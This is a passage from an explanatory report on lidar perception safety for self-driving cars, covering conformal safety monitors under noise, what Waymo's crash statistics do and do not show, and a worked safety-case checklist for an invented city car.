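| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, the uncertainty measure separated correct from false detections as well as before, but the detector produced more false ones. When the dataset changed, the measure separated them better, but its values shifted, so too many false detections passed the old threshold.

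The study covers only one network design and one type of object, cars. The nuScenes networks had about half their usual training, and their detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars before any threshold was applied. The clear and rainy scenes also differ in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the change. A better detector may have different error rates, but it would need the same number of independent trials, because that number doesn't depend on the network.

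### Noise that breaks the guarantee

An experiment with simulated lidar noise shows how far a monitor can fall short of its conformal guarantee. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small racing car that steers through corridors with 21 lidar rays. A separate monitor predicts how close the car will come to the walls over the next five steps and uses conformal prediction to add a margin that should be large enough 90% of the time.

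| Lidar data | Margin large enough |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92% |
| Three rays missing | 89% |
| Five rays missing | 88% |
| Random error between 0 and 0.9 | 74% |
| Random error between 0 and 1.0 | 72% |

Missing rays had little effect, but added noise raised the failure rate to 28%, nearly three times the intended 10%. The noise was extreme for a lidar with a range of 5 m in a corridor 1.5 m wide, and it only lengthened the measured distances. The result shows that the guarantee can fail, but not what the failure rate would be under a few centimetres of ordinary range noise.

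Lin and colleagues also tried adaptive conformal prediction, which changes the margin as the car drives. After each step, it updates the allowed error rate δₜ:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ sets how fast the allowed error rate adjusts, and eₜ is 1 if the last margin was too small and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, one failure lowers the allowed rate by 0.0045, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one failure. The long-run error rate approaches 10% even if the conditions change.

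That guarantee takes effect slowly. With these settings, the average error rate after T steps is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point therefore takes 18,100 steps, or about half an hour at ten steps a second, and a patch of fog may last only a minute. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. In simulation, the monitor was given the exact positions of the walls, but a car on the road has no labels for the pedestrians it has just missed.

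### What fleet crash records add

Crash records show how the whole car performs on real roads with real sensor noise. Waymo compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
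| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Pedestrian injury crashes were 93% lower. The human figures leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The airbag figures don't include this correction and show the same 82% reduction.

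An independent study by a US insurance institute, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. The study covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The two reductions aren't directly comparable, because the studies cover different mileage and may count different crashes.

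This is strong evidence that the complete system is safer than human drivers where it operates. Because these cars' lidars have range noise on every trip, it is also evidence that ordinary sensor noise doesn't make the cars dangerous, which no noise test on recorded scans could show.

The record is much weaker evidence about rare noise. Suppose 0.1% of the miles, about 271,000, were in dense fog. Human drivers at their average rate would have about one injury crash in that distance, so if the driverless cars had none, this would be weak evidence that they handle fog well. If they crashed at ten times that rate in fog, they would have about ten injury crashes there. Those ten would lower the overall reduction in injury crashes only from 83% to 82%, so the total could hide the problem.

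The record also doesn't isolate the lidar's performance. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes combining lidar with cameras and radar, cleaning the sensors automatically, slowing down on slippery roads and setting rules for when cars may operate in local weather. A good record could therefore mean that the lidar works well in fog, that the radar compensates for it, or that the cars don't drive in fog. The cars also travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A company with different sensors or weather rules can't rely on this record in its own safety case.

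Waymo calls the figures "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its system is ready. Crash records also come too late for a new system. A fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap". Before launch, an assessor has to rely on tests of the system's parts, including noise tests.

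### A worked checklist

The following example applies these points to an invented city car with a lidar rated at 3 cm of range noise.

The first step is to write down the claim. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) recommend stating the required performance together with the conditions under which it must hold. "The detector is robust to noise" includes neither. A testable version is "At up to 50 km/h, the detector finds a pedestrian who appears 40 m ahead after missing them in no more than three scans, in at least 99% of encounters under each listed condition."

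The limit of three scans should be based on how the car brakes. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and three missed scans, a car at 50 km/h has about 32 m left to stop, which takes firm braking of 3 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. The developer still has to show that missing 1% of encounters is acceptable for the whole car, given its other sensors.

The developer lists the conditions as clear weather, rain, light fog (visibility of 100 to 200 m) and dense fog (below 100 m). The assessor compares the list with the known causes of lidar error and finds that it omits reflections from glass, dirt on the sensor and interference from other lidars.

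**3. Check the noise evidence.** A noise sweep on recorded scans shows that recall within 40 m stays nearly constant up to 6 cm of independent range noise and collapses by 12 cm. This suggests a margin of about twice the sensor's rating. It doesn't cover a shared offset or weather, so the developer also recorded real encounters, each from a separate drive:

| Condition | Encounters | Failures | What the data show at 95% confidence | Is the 1% limit met? |
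|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 1 | Failure rate below 0.7% | Yes |
| Rain | 400 | 0 | Failure rate below 0.8% | Yes |
| Light fog | 150 | 0 | Failure rate below 2% | Not known |
| Dense fog | 60 | 9 | Failure rate above 8% | No |

The safety case relies on both the clear-weather and rain results, each with a 5% chance of error. To keep the combined chance at 5%, the assessor checks each at 97.5% confidence. The limits rise to 0.8% and 0.9%, so both still pass. The detector made no errors in light fog, but the developer needs at least 149 more encounters without a failure to support the claim at 95% confidence.

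**4. Write each gap as an objection.** Chen and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a counterargument that the developer must either answer or openly accept as a remaining risk. The assessor lists these:

| Objection | What would answer or limit it |
|---|---|
| Simulated range noise may differ from the real sensor's errors | Measurements of flat targets at several distances and temperatures |
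| A calibration offset would shift every point in the same direction | A separate test with shared offsets, and regular checks against fixed landmarks |
| Fog may blind the cameras at the same time | Recordings of all sensors in the same fog |
| Nobody has tested reflections from glass | Recordings near glass fronts, and routes that avoid them until then |
| Drivers may meet a condition that nobody listed | Reports of unexplained braking and missed objects after launch, with a rule for pausing the service |
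| An update to the network may change its behaviour | A repeat of the tests before each release |

**5. Matching driving limits to the gaps.** The car may drive at up to 50 km/h in clear weather and rain. It must not start a trip in fog and must stop somewhere safe if fog forms on the way. The developer could later ask for permission to drive slowly in fog. If the detector proved reliable only up to 20 m, the car could drive at about 33 km/h, assuming the same delay, missed scans and braking. This new claim would need its own 299 encounters, because the existing tests used pedestrians at 40 m.

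**6. The monitor also needs testing.** These limits work only if the car detects that conditions have changed. It can estimate range noise from the scatter of points on flat walls and raise an alarm when the noise reaches 6 cm, before recall drops sharply. It can estimate fog from how much the echoes weaken with distance. Patel and Jung point out that errors in such signals also count towards the risk. Suppose dense fog accounts for one encounter in 1,000, the monitor fails to detect it 5% of the time, and the detector then misses 15% of pedestrians. Undetected fog would cause a miss in 7.5 of every million encounters, compared with 150 without the monitor. The developer has to include those 7.5 in the risk for the whole car and show, with recordings of real fog, that the monitor detects dense fog the other 95% of the time.
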